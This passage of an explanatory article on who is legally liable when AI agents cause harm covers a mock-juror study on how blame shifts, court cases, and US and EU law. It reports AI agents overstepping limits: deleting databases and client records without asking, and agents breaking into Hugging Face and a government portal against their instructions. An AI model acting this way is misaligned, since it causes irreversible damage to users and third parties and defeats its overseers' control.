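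Participants who saw AI systems as more human assigned the AI hardly any more fault. At the end of the study, they rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pleasure and pain. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation with fault was 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings. Both results are compatible with no relationship, and they rule out a correlation stronger than about 0.3. But two-thirds of participants gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about feelings, so there was little variation in those ratings to correlate with fault. The questions also concerned AI in general, so the results don't show how jurors would respond if a lawyer told them that a particular agent had panicked.

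### Where the AI's share goes

When participants had to take the AI off the list, its share of the fault moved to the others. The researchers measured in two ways how much of that share went to the victim or the user.

The *absolute* measure assumes that the AI company should absorb everything the AI was blamed for. Anything the victim and the user gain between the first answer and the second is a leak:

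absolute leakage = rise in the victim's share + rise in the user's share

The *proportional* measure is more forgiving. It assumes that the three remaining parties should keep the same shares relative to each other, so each share grows by the same factor until the total is 100% again:

expected share = 100 × first share ÷ (100 − the AI's share)

Only what the victim or the user gains beyond that expected share counts as a leak.

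In their first answers about the leaked novel, three participants each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers all differed. The first participant moved the AI's entire 15% to the company, which raised the company's share to 55% and left the victim at 10% and the user at 35%.

The second participant assigned 12 to the victim, 47 to the AI company and 41 to the user. The victim gained 2 points and the user gained 6, so the absolute leak is 8. But the expected shares are about 11.8% for the victim (100 × 10 ÷ 85), 47.1% for the AI company and 41.2% for the user. The participant's answers match these apart from rounding, so the proportional leak is zero.

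The third answered 25, 30 and 45. The case was the same, except that the participant could no longer blame the software. The absolute leak is 25 points, more than the 15 previously assigned to the AI, because the AI company's share also fell, from 40% to 30%. The victim's share was about 13 points higher than expected, and the user's about 4 points higher.

Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) show an absolute leak. In 23 of these it went only to the victim, in 31 only to the user, and in 17 to both. By the proportional measure, 26 of 95 answers (27%) show a leak. (Two answers drop out because they had given the AI all of the fault, which leaves no shares to scale up.)

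The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame to the victim or the user when they can't blame the machine. Much of the 73% comes from people who, like the second participant, only made the numbers add up to 100 again. The higher figure is still useful to a victim because it shows how often the AI company would owe less than if it were liable for everything its system did. By either measure, blame shifted to the user slightly more often than to the victim, though the study's title mentions only the victim.

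Some of the changes reflected in both figures may be ordinary second thoughts, because no comparison group answered a second time with the AI still on the list. The participants all had university degrees and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers argue and have to persuade one another.

### What a leak costs on a $100,000 claim

The study's baseline used comparative negligence, under which victims lose the percentage of the award that matches their share of the fault. The baseline also required each defendant to pay only for their own share. The table applies both rules to the three answers above. For comparison, the first row shows the result if the AI kept its 15% of the fault and nobody paid that share.

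| Fault of victim / AI company / user | AI company owes | User owes | Victim recovers | Victim recovers if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 40 / 35, with 15 left on the AI | $40,000 | $35,000 | $75,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 / 55 / 35 (AI company absorbs it) | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 (proportional) | $47,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 (third participant) | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

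The third participant's victim recovers $75,000, the same as if the AI's share had gone unpaid, and the AI company owes $10,000 less than that participant's first answer implied. As the last column shows, a leak to the user can also hurt the victim, because a freelancer or a restaurant owner is much less likely than an AI company to have the money to pay.

Shifting even a small part of the AI's blame to the victim can cost the victim far more under other rules. A victim recovers nothing in a few states, including Maryland, if they bear any of the fault, and in others, such as Tennessee, if they bear half or more. Suppose a juror in Tennessee first assigns 40% of the fault to the victim, 25% to the AI company, 20% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the AI company takes on the AI's 15%, the victim recovers $60,000 of $100,000 in damages. If 10 of those points go to the victim instead, the victim's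 share reaches 50% and the victim gets nothing.

In the third phase, some participants learned about such a threshold and saw a live calculation of the money, which tested whether they would adjust their percentages to help the victim. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not heard of it. One participant who crossed it raised the AI company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, which made the company liable for everything the victim could recover. The participant's explanation assumed a promise about data safety that was not in the case. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

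The researchers conclude that lawmakers could safely adopt joint and several liability for companies and users who handle generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault, and that defendant has to recover the others' shares from them. In the table's last row, the victim would get $75,000 from the AI company even if the user were bankrupt. But the rule would not restore the $15,000 that the victim lost when the third participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%. The researchers acknowledge that it would also not help in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim, and that it could be expensive for small AI companies.

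Their evidence that juries wouldn't abuse the rule is encouraging but thin. None of the four thresholds had a significant effect on its own, but the true effect of one could be as large as 15 percentage points, and the four combined showed a small shift in the victim's favour.

### Who should take on the AI's share?

The word "leakage" suggests that the blame originally belonged with the AI company. The researchers don't commit to that view, but they mention two legal comparisons that support it.

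The first compares an AI system to an employee. An employer who is liable for an employee's wrongful act takes on the employee's entire share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case that the study cites, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%, past the 60% at which Pennsylvania makes one defendant liable for the whole award.

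The second compares the AI system to a product, whose maker may have to pay for the harm it causes even if the maker wasn't careless. The study uses both comparisons to point to the same defendant, but for most AI agents they point to different companies. The accounting firm's agent did the firm's work, so the firm resembles an employer if the agent is treated like an employee, but the claim would be against the agent's maker if it is treated like a faulty product. A court that wanted to assign the agent's 15% to "the company" would have to choose between the two comparisons.

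When a party at fault can't pay, American courts also usually divide that party's share among the others in proportion to their own fault. In a 1983 California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80%. Like a bankrupt defendant, an AI system has no money. But a bankrupt person made choices that nobody else is answerable for, while an agent's choices depend on its training, permissions and task, each of which somebody controlled.

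For that reason, a leak to the user isn't always a mistake. If a juror first blames the agent for deleting the client's records and then moves that blame to the office manager who gave it an administrator's password, the juror has traced the agent's power to the person who granted it. A leak to the victim is harder to defend. In the deleted-data case, the store owner had ignored two warnings about backups, but the juror already knew that when giving the first answer. Learning that software can't be sued gives the juror no new reason to think the store owner was careless.

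### "The AI did it" as a defence

Companies have already tried to deny responsibility for what their software did. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy, stated on another page of its site, was not to give the reduction after travel, and it refused to pay.

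Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one more than the other. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

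The case can't support the general claim that companies answer for their AI, though people often cite it as proof. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and the chatbot had only given information, not used a password or deleted anything. Moffatt also needed more than the tribunal's rejection of Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. If no reasonable precaution could have prevented the chatbot's error, Moffatt might still have lost.

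California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously" caused the harm. This applies to developers, product makers and companies that only use an agent. The law expressly preserves their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was at fault.

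If the accounting firm is in California and its client sues, the firm can't defend itself by claiming that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the client should have kept copies, or that the developer knew the model was reckless and didn't warn anyone. Some of these arguments may be sound. If the client also sues the developer, the developer can reply that a person with the same password could have done everything the agent did.

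A lawyer who may not argue that the agent acted autonomously may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, using the agent's autonomy as the main evidence. That argument is legitimate, because the law doesn't normally hold people liable in negligence for a kind of harm they had no reason to expect. But it should fail when the kind of harm was predictable and only the details were a surprise. For example, anyone who gives an agent an administrator's password can foresee that it may delete files, even if they can't predict which ones.

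AB 316 doesn't prevent blame leakage either. Jurors will still hear that the agent chose the files, and a defendant may present evidence that the victim was at fault. A juror who privately blames the agent will have to assign its share of the fault to someone else.

### What a claimant still has to prove

Rejecting the autonomy defence only stops a company from using the AI as a substitute defendant. The claimant still has to prove what their kind of claim requires, and the agent's behaviour can matter differently from one kind of claim to another.

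| Kind of claim | What the claimant has to prove | Where the agent's behaviour can still matter |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a careless act or omission, and foreseeable damage that resulted from it | Whether anyone could have expected the agent to do this |
| Breach of contract | A promise, a breach and a loss | Rarely, unless the contract excludes or limits liability for it |
| Product liability without fault | A defect, a kind of damage that the law covers, and a link between them | Whether the behaviour is itself evidence of a defect |
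| Hacking law | Intentional access without authority | Whether any person intended the access |

Carelessness and causation are separate questions. Suppose the office manager carelessly gave the agent an administrator's password, but the agent deleted the records through a fault in the archive software that any password would have triggered. The carelessness didn't cause the loss, so a negligence claim based on the password would fail. Lawyers test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the careless act. Imagining one missing barrier in place, which helped to sort out the causes of the PocketOS deletion, serves the same purpose.

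A product can be defective even if its maker was careful, and it can cause harm without being defective. An agent that deletes the wrong file once in a million tasks may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. An agent that deletes a live database without asking is easier to call defective if a confirmation step would have been simple to add. In either case, the claimant needs evidence of how the product worked at the time of the failure, including its settings and version, and the defendant usually holds that evidence.

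Losses like PocketOS's raise another difficulty because they are mainly losses of money and data. Many American courts leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law, and software contracts often limit what the supplier has to pay. If an agent deletes a business's data, the business's legal claim may therefore depend more on the terms of service than on the agent's autonomy.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

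The European Union has replaced its 1985 rules on defective products with a directive that expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Hennis (2026) explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that the directive counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the claimant can't prove that anyone was at fault.

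Liability under the directive isn't automatic, since the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the directive makes that proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence the victim can't see, such as the agent's logs, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely.

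The directive also lets a victim claim full compensation from any one of several companies liable for the same damage, which is the rule the mock-juror study recommends for the United States. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by showing that a third party contributed to the harm, but it may owe less, or nothing, if the injured person was at fault. Shifting blame to the victim can therefore lower compensation in Europe too.

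The directive would not have helped most of the people who lost data in the best-known agent failures. It covers injury to people, damage to their property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Hennis gives the example of a sales team whose agent mistakenly merges two customer records and loses one customer's history. The directive doesn't cover that loss because the data was for work. For the same reason, it would not cover PocketOS's bookings, SaaStr's executive records or the accounting client's files. A parent whose agent erased ten years of family photographs could have a claim.

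Another clause may matter more to a company that deploys an agent. It treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, as the product's manufacturer. The EU's AI Act, which sets duties instead of compensation, has a similar rule for high-risk systems. It also requires deployers of those systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On paper, at least, a deployer can't name someone as the system's owner without giving them the power to stop it.

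Hennis concludes that "AI agent liability follows control" under both European laws and in the view of the head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That is roughly true of the AI Act, but the directive makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if a customer gave the instruction and controlled the agent from then on.

### Ferguson's hammer

The FTC enforces American consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was asked about an OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government health portal. According to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and have "wills and desires of their own", and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences. He promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing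 of these tools" while he was chairman.

He also said that in many of these cases a company had announced that its agents had escaped its control, but the audit trails (logs of who told a system to do what) showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared this to a joke in which a man tells a computer to hack a website and is then shocked when it does.

This claim is wrong about the incident with the best public evidence, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face against their instructions. Nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a volume, either. Ferguson was right, however, that the audit trail is the place to look, and his legal conclusion doesn't depend on whether the agents followed their instructions. If the head of a hammer flies off and hits a bystander, a court can ask whether the user swung it carelessly and whether the maker attached the head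 properly, without attributing any intent to the hammer.

Ferguson's wording and Hennis's title both tie liability to instructions. This is risky because a company would have a better defence if its agent disobeyed than if it obeyed, though an agent that ignores its instructions is the more dangerous product. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, avoids this problem by asking who gave the agent its authority. Someone chose the model, connected it to tools, issued its credentials and decided whether it had to ask before acting, and they remain responsible for those choices whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

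Brinsa also points out that the remarks are not law. Ferguson was stating his own view at a conference, with no rule, statute or court decision behind it. His record suggests a narrower position than his hammer remark does. In September 2024, when he was an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a company isn't liable just because its product can be used to deceive, unless it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use it illegally. But on the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do. The FTC set aside its Rytr order in December 2025.

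Together, these positions would put a company at risk for overstating its control over an agent or ignoring signs of misuse, but not simply for selling a powerful agent. The FTC could apply this approach to Cursor's promise of "destructive guardrails" if it could show that the promise misled customers.

In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan predicts that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails will become an unofficial national standard. Companies would then need tamper-proof records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Keeping such records would be sensible even if no such standard emerges. Days after the speech, news broke that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported that the agency planned to seek testimony from executives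 at leading developers. An investigation can produce evidence that no reporter could get, but it doesn't mean that anyone has broken the law.

### Who pays in America when nobody intended the harm

After the first break-ins by agents in the summer of 2026, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet say who was liable when an agent hacked a company without any human telling it to. Lawyers who study the question still disagree with Ferguson, whose speech made the answer sound obvious, mainly because they are thinking of different laws.

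The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authority. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that this requirement makes civil and criminal hacking laws poorly suited to agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm agrees with Ferguson that an agent's actions are not independent of the people who made it. But a prosecutor has to prove what a person intended. OpenAI intended to test its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment, and the agents that reached Hugging Face have no intent that the law recognises.

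This doesn't prevent a claim for negligence, which requires carelessness, not intent. A company that runs a hacking test without monitoring can be careless even if it didn't intend the result. But if a developer took every reasonable precaution and the user made an innocent request, neither was careless, and the victim may have no claim against either. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, was referring to such cases when he warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. His remark comes from a Bloomberg report summarised in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

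This legal gap is narrower than the philosophers' responsibility gap, and lawmakers can close it by requiring someone to pay, without deciding who deserves blame. The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". If existing law doesn't make them liable in the hard cases, that guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has also warned AI companies that it won't tolerate late incident reports or "a failure to take responsibility", but the warning doesn't give victims grounds to sue.

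Two proposals in Congress deal with the gap differently, according to Stanciuc. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. A victim would have to show that the limits were unreasonable, so a careful developer whose agent broke into a company would not have to pay. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

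The argument for Trahan's approach is that a developer who profits from an agent can spread the cost of the damage better than a stranger whose systems the agent damages. The California judge Roger Traynor made the same argument about exploding bottles in 1944, when he wrote that a manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and pass the cost on to the public. The main argument against the approach is that a developer would also pay for failures it could do little to prevent, such as those that began with a customer's badly stored password, and the customer would then have less reason to be careful.

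From January 2027, when someone sues under Colorado's discrimination law over an important decision that an automated system influenced, the court will divide fault between the system's developer and its deployer according to how much each contributed. The AI is assigned no share of the fault, and the court will need evidence about what each company controlled.

Much of the legal uncertainty in the United States concerns agents that break into strangers' computers, but the accounting firm's client has a simpler case. The firm promised to look after the records, yet it gave its agent a password that opened all of them and kept no backup. The client can sue for breach of contract or negligence without a new law from Congress and without proving that anyone intended the deletion.
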